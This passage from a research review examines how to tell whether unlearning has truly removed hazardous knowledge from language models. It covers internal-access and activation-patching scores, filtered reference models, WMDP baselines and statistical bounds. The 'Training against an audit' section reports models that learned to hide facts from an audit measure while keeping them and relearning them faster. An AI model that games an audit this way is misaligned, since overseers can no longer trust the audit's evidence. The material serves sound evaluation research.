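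Song and colleagues applied the test to 398 published models unlearned with eight methods. Access was above the reference level in 85% of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69. Medians for individual methods ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know".

They then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, and did the same with the reference model. Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). The correlation with the amount of excess recovery was weaker, at 0.35, but it was positive within each of the eight methods, so J-Access also tracks differences between models unlearned with the same method.

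J-Access's weakest result was a correlation of only 0.18 with excess recovery among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the models a developer would most want to check. J-Access is therefore more useful for confirming that poorly unlearned models are at risk than for ranking models that already look safe.

J-Access also fails to predict which facts will return. Song and colleagues found a 0.504 probability that a fact that came back had a higher score than one that stayed hidden, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts instead of erasing them one by one, so retraining on a few facts reopens the route for the rest. If they are right, J-Access measures how thoroughly the route is blocked, and a developer cannot use it to certify that a particular fact is gone.

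### Copying activations into the original model

Lee and colleagues measure residual knowledge with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. Computing their score requires the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model. Each test item is a question followed by its answer.

The examiner first records the log-probability that the original model gives to the answer. The examiner then copies the reference model's activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the original model predicts the answer. The reference model never learned the fact, so the log-probability falls if that layer normally carries the fact. The examiner ignores layers where this drop, D₁, is 0.05 or less. Repeating the procedure with the unlearned model's activations gives a second drop, D₂.

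If unlearning has removed the fact from that layer, D₂ should be about as large as D₁. If the fact is intact, D₂ should be close to zero. The depth score for one fact is

Σ D₁ × min(1, max(0, D₂/D₁)) / Σ D₁

with the sums running over the layers that count. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for removal down to the reference level.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", and the model had learned to reply that it did not know. At layer 11, D₁ was 0.84 and D₂ was 0.09, so the layer had lost about a tenth of its information about the answer. The depth score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method, which converts each layer's activations directly into words, gave 0.80 for the same fact and would have suggested that most of that information was gone.

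Lee and colleagues tested the depth score on 30 models that had seen the target material and 30 that had not. In 97.1% of random pairings between the two groups, the model that had not seen the material scored higher. The best measure based on written output or answer probabilities did almost as well, at 94.7%. The depth score had a larger advantage when they briefly retrained the models. On a scale where 1 means that the unlearned and reference models change equally, it reached 0.90 and the other measure reached 0.23. Compressing the models hardly affected either measure.

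A depth-score threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups. Lee and colleagues also list the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, chosen without using the depth score. Six of the eight scored below the threshold.

*TULIP* (2026) describes a general problem with activation patching. The model that receives the activations often already contains the fact, so its later layers may produce the answer from partial information. The depth score uses the original model as the receiver, and that model contains the fact. Lee and colleagues' comparison with the reference model partly deals with this, because it excludes layers where the original model can still answer after receiving activations from a model that lacks the fact. But an unlearned model might retain partial information that only the original model can turn into an answer, and its depth score would then be too low.

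The score can also be too high. Scrambled activations would make the original model fail at least as badly as activations from a model that lacks the knowledge, and the formula counts any drop larger than D₁ as complete removal. RMU scrambles activations on purpose, so a model could get a high depth score after RMU and still have the knowledge in its weights. Lee and colleagues accept that the score cannot distinguish excessive damage from perfect unlearning, and they advise examiners to check general ability too.

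Across models, the depth score and J-Access mostly agree, with a rank correlation of −0.72. The correlation is negative because high access goes with shallow removal. The two measures seem to disagree on some methods. NPO had a median J-Access of 0.00, which suggests removal, but the selected NPO model had a depth score of only 0.62. UNDIAL, which trains a model on altered versions of its own predictions, had a median J-Access of 0.88, which suggests almost no removal, but a depth score of 0.87, which suggests almost complete removal. The J-Access figures cover many versions of each method and the depth scores cover only one, which may explain part of the disagreement.

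### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

No one has published WMDP results for either test. Both groups used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that a model learns only in fine-tuning. This matters because, in Deeb and Roger's experiments, two methods that seemed to remove recently learned birthdays had failed on facts from the original training. A measure that works on TOFU might likewise miss knowledge that the model picked up from thousands of documents.

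Hazardous knowledge usually lacks a reference model too, but the depth score can be computed from D₂ alone. The D₂-only score ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A developer could therefore use it to compare methods on hazardous biology, but without D₁ they could not tell how large a drop would mean the knowledge was gone.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examine the internals of models unlearned on WMDP, but they measure change rather than knowledge. They calculate how much a small adjustment to each weight changes the model's error on a given text, and compare the pattern before and after unlearning. After RMU, the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B had changed by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for related text that the model was supposed to keep, and 0.2% for general text. The margins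 of error for the first two figures overlap, so RMU may have affected the neighbouring subjects as much as the target. Three other methods changed the pattern for hazardous text by less than 0.1%.

Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change does not prove removal. Lee and colleagues tried a related measure on their 60 models, and it separated those with the knowledge from those without it only 71% of the time. Such measures may be more useful for spotting methods that barely change the model or that damage its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

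### Training against an audit

If a low J-Access score is associated with less recovery, a developer might try to improve unlearning by training the model to score low. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the unlearning loss that penalizes access, and they ran the training three times at each penalty strength.

| Strength of penalty | J-Access | Depth score | General ability | Recovery after retraining |
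|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |

J-Access fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten facts afterwards. The depth score, which the training did not target, hardly changed. The models had apparently learned to keep the names out of the places J-Access measures, while the knowledge stayed where it was. The rise in recovery needs to be replicated, because there were only three runs and the fall in J-Access was modest, but there is no sign that the penalty removed any knowledge.

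Other models in the same study resisted retraining. Recovery was only 0.025 for a gradient ascent model with a depth score of 0.97, compared with 0.800 for one with a depth score of 0.34. RMU showed the same contrast, with a recovery of 0.000 for a deep version and 0.695 for a shallow one. However, Song and colleagues give no figure for the general ability of the RMU models, and a badly damaged model might also fail to recover.

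DF-MCQ raises the same concern, because it trains the model to produce the flat probabilities that examiners then measure. The problem can also arise without an explicit penalty. Lee and colleagues propose using the depth score to choose among training settings, and in their experiments this favoured longer or more forceful unlearning. Choosing among a few settings optimises for the score much less strongly than training on it directly, but a developer who picks the model with the best depth score still needs a different test to judge it. Retraining alongside a reference model is the obvious candidate.

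## What a model that never learned the material would score

A reference model is also useful before any retraining, because it shows what score to aim for. A model without the hazardous knowledge can still use general science, reasoning or flaws in the questions to rule out some options. Similarly, someone who has never baked, if asked what gives a meringue its volume, might rule out melted butter and cold milk because neither holds air, and would then have a 50% chance of choosing correctly between the other two options. Most researchers aim for 25%, which assumes blind guessing. If models without the hazardous knowledge can rule out options on WMDP, that target is too low for clean removal, and unlearning that reaches it has probably damaged something else.

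### Answering without the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They then gave three open models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

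All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, 32% of the exam. If their successes had been independent, they would have overlapped on only about 179 questions, so the models were evidently responding to the same features of the options.

Some of those features are flaws, but others reflect knowledge. One of the 405 questions asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply. The right option is the longest and also a textbook description of how these viruses copy themselves. A model could choose it for its length or because it knows basic virology.

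O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They dropped a question only if all three models got it right, so some clues remain in the other questions. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that Llama 3.3 still picked the right option on 33.5% of the robust set without seeing the question, and the other two models did so on 28.7% and 26.8%.

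### Models trained on filtered data

The most direct evidence of how a model would score without hazardous knowledge comes from models that were never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the training data for one model unfiltered. For the others, they listed 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two.

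The strong filter dropped all the flagged documents, 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept the flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless.

| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 solvable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
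| 868 in the robust set | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 in the cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The cloze version hides the options from the model and counts the option whose wording the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

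On the full exam, the filtered models scored about 40%, more than ten standard errors above chance. On the cloze version, they scored about 25%. The right target score therefore depends on the format, and 25% is reasonable only when the model cannot compare the options.

Leftover knowledge does not explain the filtered models' scores well, which weakens one defense of the 25% target. The models may have learned some of the material, since the list of terms caught only 98% of the relevant papers in a test set and other documents may teach the same facts in plainer words. With options, the strongly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, both on the 405 questions and on the robust set. If remembered facts explained this, it should also have kept about half of the lead on the cloze version and scored 31%. It scored 24.4%, nearly five standard errors lower.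 Most of the remaining advantage seems to come from seeing the options side by side, though these figures cannot separate flaws in the questions from elimination based on general biology.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, each gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed the same.

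In another experiment, they had a chatbot rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the results to the training data. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that training on text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the tests.

### A different ignorant score for each model

The 40% figure does not carry over to other models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also trained pairs of models with and without filtering, this time removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, so their unfiltered model scored lower than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered ones. The two studies are hard to compare because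 Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and may have used questions from other parts of WMDP.

Chen and colleagues describe the change as a 33% reduction in harmful capability, which they calculated by dividing the 2.9-point fall in score by the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over chance. This assumes that a version of their model with no hazardous knowledge would score 25%, the same as chance. If it would score 30% instead, the same fall would be 78% of what the filter could have achieved.

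### Scores lower than ignorance would give

Unlearning can make a model score lower than one that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, which trains a model to make its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the robust set but slightly higher ones on the cloze version. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that circuit breaking removed more.

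An open-book test helps to explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues had a chatbot write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking still answered badly, which a lack of knowledge cannot explain. Further training on Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

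In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a similar overshoot with RMU. They trained models of up to one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then applied RMU to the filtered model. Accuracy is often near chance in models this small, so they measured loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the wording of the right answer. The table gives the increase in loss over an unfiltered model at the largest size. The last column gives how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model.

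| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU raised the medical loss to almost four times the filtered model's and more than doubled the harm to biology. But the model needed only about 50,000 more tokens to catch up, so most of the extra drop in displayed knowledge was shallow.

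DETER shows that a model can do worse than an ignorant one without its unlearning being superficial. It interrupts ordinary training at regular intervals with a gradient ascent step on the removed documents. The resulting model was also far worse at medicine than the filtered one, but it needed twenty times as much text to catch up. A developer who mainly fears retraining might reasonably want a model that does worse than an ignorant one, but the score alone does not show whether that deficit will last.

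### Damage to safe knowledge nearby

If low scores come partly from damage, accuracy should also fall on harmless questions about neighbouring subjects. To test this, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya extended WMDP in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2027). They sorted the hazardous questions in each domain into 25 categories and had GPT-5.2 write four safe questions close to each category. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions and on the 100 safe ones.

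| Method | Llama-3-8B, hazardous | Llama-3-8B, safe | Zephyr-7B, hazardous | Zephyr-7B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | 100% | 65.9% | 98% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 26% | 31.7% | 47% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 48% | 26.6% | 28% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 36% | 25.3% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 29% | 45.6% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 38% | 30.7% | 36% |

After RMU, Llama scored almost exactly 25% on the hazardous questions, which most examiners would call ideal, but its score on questions it was meant to keep answering also fell from 100% to 26%. Across the ten unlearned models, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.95, and no model came within two points of chance on the hazardous questions while still answering at least a third of the safe ones correctly.

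This damage may not show up in MMLU scores. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's school and college biology questions, but it lost 51 points on the safe questions written by GPT-5.2.

The new questions also have weaknesses. With 100 questions, scores have a standard error of up to five percentage points. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but nobody with the right expertise checked the biology ones. The original models' near-perfect scores suggest that the questions are easy, perhaps because they contain clues. But a working model should fail easy questions last, so a fall to 26% on them is stronger evidence that the model is no longer working properly.

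Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for the same damage in written answers. They took keywords from the forget sets and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For instance, the word "mix" in a text about explosives might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. For as many as 75.2% of these questions, the unlearned model's answer received the lowest grade, usually because it was incomplete or gibberish, even though the original model could answer the question.

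Ko and colleagues also report 98.7% for questions on more distant subjects. They trained a question-writing model by rewarding it whenever the unlearned model answered badly, then kept the questions that had earned the highest reward, so the figure does not measure how common the damage is.

A model that produces gibberish when a harmless question mentions a virus will probably also fail an exam question that mentions one, whether or not its weights still contain the answer. This kind of damage can lead to scores much like those of a model that never learned the material. If O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model lost no facts but answered 46% of the biology questions at random, it would score about 40% overall, 51% on the 405 questions that can be solved from the answer options alone, and 35% on the robust set. The strongly filtered model's scores are nearly the same.

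### What the forget set could have taught

The right target also depends on what the developer is trying to remove. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) propose an unlearning method that lowers the probability of only the least predictable words in each forget-set text. The method worked on four benchmarks but lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only three to five points. To find out why, they checked whether the forget set contains the answers.

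For each question, they searched the forget set for every word of at least seven characters in the right answer, excluding common words. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. For example, the answer to a question about Windows passwords mentions a "special" character, and the matching document uses "specially" in a passage about Android phone memory. The one real match was a command for setting up a hacking tool.

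Hu and colleagues estimate that 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity answers can be learned from the forget set. That range is too narrow to rest on five examples, because one real match in five is compatible with anything from under 1% to about a third of the exam. They also treat 46.1% as an upper limit, but their search would miss an answer made of short words or numbers even if the forget set explained it in full. Still, some of the questions clearly test skills that no document in the forget set could teach, such as working out by hand what a short program prints.

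If unlearning meant removing only the influence of the forget set, the ideal score for Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity would be only a little below its original 44%. RMU's 28.2% makes sense only if the aim is to remove the whole capability. Hu and colleagues point out that such a low score could come from removing knowledge or from disrupting the model's reasoning about the subject in general.

Matching words measures only crudely what a text teaches. It would be better to take a model that lacks the knowledge, train it on the forget set and see which answers it learns. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, did part of this. It trained the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on text drawn mostly from WMDP's forget data and estimated how much each token helped on the robust biology questions. Leaving out the tokens with the highest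 estimates raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out random tokens. The same method could show which questions the forget set helps with.

### Comparing a model with its reference

With a reference model, an examiner can measure the score of a model that never learned the material instead of assuming it. The rescaling used for J-Access also works for exam accuracy. The result is 0% if the unlearned model scores the same as the reference model, and 100% if it scores the same as the original model.

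If an unlearned version of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 26%, the result would be 4% with 25% as the reference, but −108% with the strongly filtered model's 39.9% as the reference. A large negative value can indicate damage or avoidance, and a developer who aims for 25% would mistake either one for success.

A single total can still hide differences, as the example of random choices on 46% of the questions shows. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* raises a related objection to TOFU's main measure of forgetting, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a few chosen wordings of an answer. The result depends heavily on which wordings are chosen. The paper proposes FADE, which compares the whole distribution of texts the unlearned model writes with that of a model trained only on the retain set. A model that replaces a fact with gibberish would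 fail this comparison, because a model that never learned the fact writes fluent wrong answers.

Matching the reference model's output is necessary for clean removal but not sufficient. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the reference. A newly initialised model that had learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the reference. The first model's weights had kept the knowledge of Korean without it affecting the output, so even a model with a perfect FADE result would still need a relearning test.

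Reference models for hazardous knowledge are rare mainly because someone has to train a second model from scratch. Training a single model for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the project's computing contract came to $476,000. These models are small and not competitive with others of their size. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher, said that most academic and nonprofit groups cannot afford such work. Companies could, but they reveal little about their training data.

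Even with enough money, no single reference model is the correct one. In the medical experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, removing single tokens raised the medical loss more than twice as much as removing whole documents. Both models are "trained without medicine", so the same unlearned model could look damaged compared with one and insufficiently unlearned compared with the other.

### Differential item functioning

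Psychometrics has a standard check for questions that work differently in two groups of equal ability, called differential item functioning (DIF). An arithmetic question about sailing, for instance, may be harder for inland children than for coastal children who are equally good at arithmetic. Examiners sort the test-takers into bands by ability, usually using the total score, and compare the two groups within each band. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio:

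α = Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the first group, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the second group, and N is the total of all four. If both groups are equally likely to answer the question correctly within each band, α is about 1. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second answer correctly in every band, α is 1.5.

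For unlearning, the two groups could be filtered models and unlearned models, sorted into bands by their scores on general subjects other than biology. Sorting them by WMDP score would be a mistake, because unlearning changes that score directly, and a damaged model would end up in the same band as an ignorant one. The most informative questions would be those where the longest option is correct. A model can notice which option is longest without any hazardous knowledge, so if unlearned models miss these questions more often than equally able filtered models, the likely reason is damage or avoidance.

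It is unclear whether anyone has run this check on unlearned models. The shortage of models to test would be a serious obstacle. DIF normally needs at least dozens of test-takers in each group, and O'Brien and colleagues released only seven fully trained filtered models without circuit breaking, all with the same architecture and largely the same training data.

### An experiment that could settle the question

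Researchers could test the 25% target with the published models from *Deep Ignorance* by applying RMU, NPO and other methods to the unfiltered model and comparing each resulting model with the filtered ones. If a method removes the knowledge without other damage, the resulting model should score about 40% on the full biology exam and about 25% on the cloze version. It should also choose the longest option about as often as the filtered models do, answer correctly when the prompt contains the relevant abstract, and keep its scores on safe questions about neighbouring subjects. A damaged model would fall towards 25% on the full exam and fail at least some of the other tests.

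The exam is long enough to distinguish a score of 25% from one of 40%, since the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most two points. However, the result would hold only for one subject and for small models. A larger model trained on filtered data would probably know more general science and be better at spotting clues, so it could score well above 40% without having learned the material.

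## How small a remainder a test can rule out

Even if researchers agreed on what an ignorant model would score, no test could show that an unlearned model knows nothing. A model that still knows a few answers can score 25% if its guesses on the rest are slightly unlucky. A test can only show that the remaining knowledge is probably below some amount, which depends mainly on the number and format of the questions. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method brings WMDP accuracy "close to the chance-level regime", but that description puts no limit on what the model still knows.

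### Scores that are not significantly above chance

A significance test calculates how often blind guessing would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers call the score significantly above chance. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a score must exceed 27.0% to meet that standard.

A near-chance score on a short test is weak evidence of removal, because a model that retains some of the knowledge can easily get one. On 20 four-option questions, a model could get 8 right, or 40%, without scoring significantly above chance. Even on 100 questions, a model that retained 5% of the answers would fail to score significantly above chance about four times in five.

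A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating such a result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

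### Fixing the tolerable remainder first

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets the largest tolerable remainder, then assumes the model knows at least that much. The evaluator can claim removal only if the score is too low to be consistent with that assumption, so using fewer questions now makes the claim harder to support.

Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a generic drug works like the original. The test has two limits because the generic could be too strong or too weak. Lakens also describes a version with only an upper limit, which suits checking whether too much knowledge remains after unlearning.

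The simplest way to run the test is to calculate a 95% upper confidence bound on the model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy were above this bound, a score as low as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time. The claim of removal passes if the bound is below the limit.

Suppose an unlearned model scores 25.3% on the biology questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions as

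SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

which is √(0.253 × 0.747 / 1,273), or 0.0122. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors above the score, at 0.253 + 0.020 = 0.273. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows could be as high as (0.273 − 0.25)/0.75, or 3.1%. That is about 39 questions. An examiner who had set the limit at 5% could claim removal, but one who had set it at 3% could not.

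This bound applies to the share of answers the model knows. The same exam would measure the model's ability θ much less precisely. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, so the bound does not cover kinds of questions that are missing from the exam.

Strict limits are hard to meet even for a model that knows nothing:

| Largest tolerable remainder | Highest score that passes | Chance that a blind guesser passes |
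|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.7% | 92% |
| 3% | 25.2% | 59% |
| 1% | 23.7% | 15% |

A model has to score below chance to meet the 1% limit, so most models that had lost all the hazardous knowledge would fail. The examiner should also set a minimum score, because a model that avoids right answers would pass. The exam would need about 20,600 questions for a model that guesses at random to meet the 1% limit 80% of the time.

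### Choosing the limit

Researchers cannot tell from the exam results how large a remainder is tolerable. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule, and that the choice depends on the consequences of acting on the result. They recommend that researchers state and justify their limits. When researchers have no other basis for a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect.

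Setting the acceptable remainder at the smallest one the test can rule out may be reasonable in a psychology laboratory, but it is a poor rule for hazardous knowledge. If a model guesses blindly on 100 four-option questions, the smallest remainder the test can rule out 80% of the time is about 14%. That figure depends on the number of questions, not on whether it is safe for a model to know 14% of the answers.

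If an ignorant model would score more than 25%, the limits should lie on either side of the reference model's score. On the biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, a gap of 12.9 points. If an unlearned model also scored 39.9%, the upper bound on its true lead over the filtered model would be 3.2 points. That is about a quarter of the gap, so the unlearned model could still have up to a quarter of the knowledge that the filter removed.

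Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the bound would fall to 2.3 points, or 18% of the gap.

Miller also suggests scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right letter, which removes the luck of choosing one letter. If this probability averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between questions, the upper bound on the average would be 25.5%, equivalent to retaining only 0.6% of the answers. As with entropy, the examiner has to read this average alongside ordinary accuracy. A model that assigned 26% probability to the right letter on every question, and less to each of the others, would average close to chance but still answer every question correctly.

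### No right answers in 300

Written answers allow much tighter bounds because a model can rarely guess them. If a model's true rate of right answers is p, its chance of getting none of 300 independent questions right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so if the model gets none right, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%.

Drug researchers use the same calculation when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. They call it the rule of three, because the 95% bound is close to 3/n for n participants. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, which a developer might prefer for dangerous knowledge, the bound for 300 questions is 1.5%.

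*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the more general Clopper-Pearson bound, which also works when the model gets some answers right. One right answer in 300 raises the 95% bound to 1.6%.

These figures depend on how well the examiner can detect knowledge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the model refuses 200 of the 300 questions, the examiner has only 100 answers to judge, and the bound is 3% for the questions the model attempts. If the model answers all 300 but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of answers, a model with no knowledge would typically get three marks, and the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

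Even a bound of 1% covers only knowledge that the model shows under the conditions of the test.

### Bounds for a single skill

A skill-level profile may show where knowledge has survived, but each skill has fewer questions than the whole exam. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. The bound then depends on the size of the subgroup:

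| Exam | Result | Upper bound on accuracy | Largest share the model could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 four-option questions | 25.3% | 27.3% | 3.1% |
| 100 four-option questions on one skill | 25% | 32.1% | 9.5% |
| 300 written answers | None right | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 written answers on one skill | None right | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Suppose a developer has 100 four-option questions on each of fourteen skills and wants to show that a model knows less than 10% of every skill. A model that guessed every answer would pass on any one skill about 55% of the time, but it would pass on all fourteen only about once in 4,000 attempts. If the questions required written answers instead, a model that got none right would pass on every skill.

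### Several questions about one fact

The calculations so far assume local independence, which fails when several questions test the same fact. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between results within each group. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the squared standard error by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 1, each group counts as one question. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that calculates such errors from question-by-question results.

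In Miller's comparison of three benchmarks, correcting the standard errors made them 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same arithmetic questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, they became only 1.10 times as large. If the DROP ratio applied to WMDP's biology questions, a score of 25.3% would be consistent with the model knowing up to 8.5% of the answers, instead of up to 3.1%.

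The effect is probably smaller near chance, where most right answers are lucky guesses, because a lucky guess on one question does not make one on a related question more likely. If WMDP had four questions on every fact and the model either knew a fact or guessed independently, the limit would rise only from 3.1% to 3.4%. Guesses that follow a pattern, such as always choosing the longest option, could make answers more correlated.

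Written answers lose more precision, because lucky guesses are too rare to do much to weaken the correlation between answers about the same fact. If 300 written questions covered only 75 facts, and the model always answered all four questions on a fact or none of them, the exam would contain 75 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound would be 3.9% instead of 1%.

### When a few facts carry most of the danger

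A limit on the average knowledge remaining across questions can mislead if some facts are far more dangerous than others. Suppose ten of the 1,273 biology questions account for half the danger. A model that knew only those ten answers would know 0.8% of the exam and would usually pass a 5% limit, although half the danger remained.

An examiner could instead give each question a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and estimate

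R = Σ wᵢkᵢ

where kᵢ is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it does not. In the example, R is 0.5. But weighting also makes the exam less precise, because half the result now depends on ten questions. Its standard error would be about the same as on an unweighted exam of 40 questions. A weighted score of 25.3% would have an upper bound of about 37%, so R could be as high as 16%.

For the weights to be useful, experts would have to rate the danger of each fact before anyone sees the results. They would also have to decide how to treat facts that are dangerous only in combination, which a simple sum of weights cannot represent. The examiner would then need many different questions on the most dangerous facts. Because publishing the weights would show attackers which facts to look for, outsiders could not easily check them.

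For the most dangerous facts, the examiner can also sample many answers to the same question. Scholten and colleagues point out that a leak in a small fraction of samples can be as serious as a widespread one. If none of 1,000 samples reveals a fact, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak is 0.3% per sample. At that rate, an attacker who took 64 samples would have a 17% chance of getting the fact at least once.

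Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for answers that reveal part of a fact. It is much looser because it holds for every leakage threshold at once. If none of 300 answers exceeds a chosen threshold, the bound on the chance that the next one will is 7%. It falls to 1% if the examiner fixes the threshold in advance and counts each answer as either leaking or not. Internal tests cannot yet replace sampling, since J-Access could not predict which individual facts would return after retraining.

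### Testing the measures

A narrow bound is little use if the score does not reflect knowledge. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that abilities estimated from benchmark scores can instead reflect model size. A measure of hazardous knowledge could likewise appear to work because it separates large models from small ones.

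Researchers can check a measure by trying it on models whose knowledge they control. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve measures, using Llama-3.2-1B and the invented authors in TOFU. They trained 30 models on material about the authors to be forgotten, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar material without the target facts.

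Faithfulness here is the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A useless measure would have a faithfulness of 0.5, and a perfect one would have a faithfulness of 1.

They also tested robustness on about 400 models unlearned with eight methods. For each measure, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or still appeared to have the knowledge. One test retrained the remaining models on the forgotten material and compared their gains with those of a reference model. The other compressed each model's weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge, and checked whether the measured knowledge rose. Each test gives a score of at most 1.

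| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
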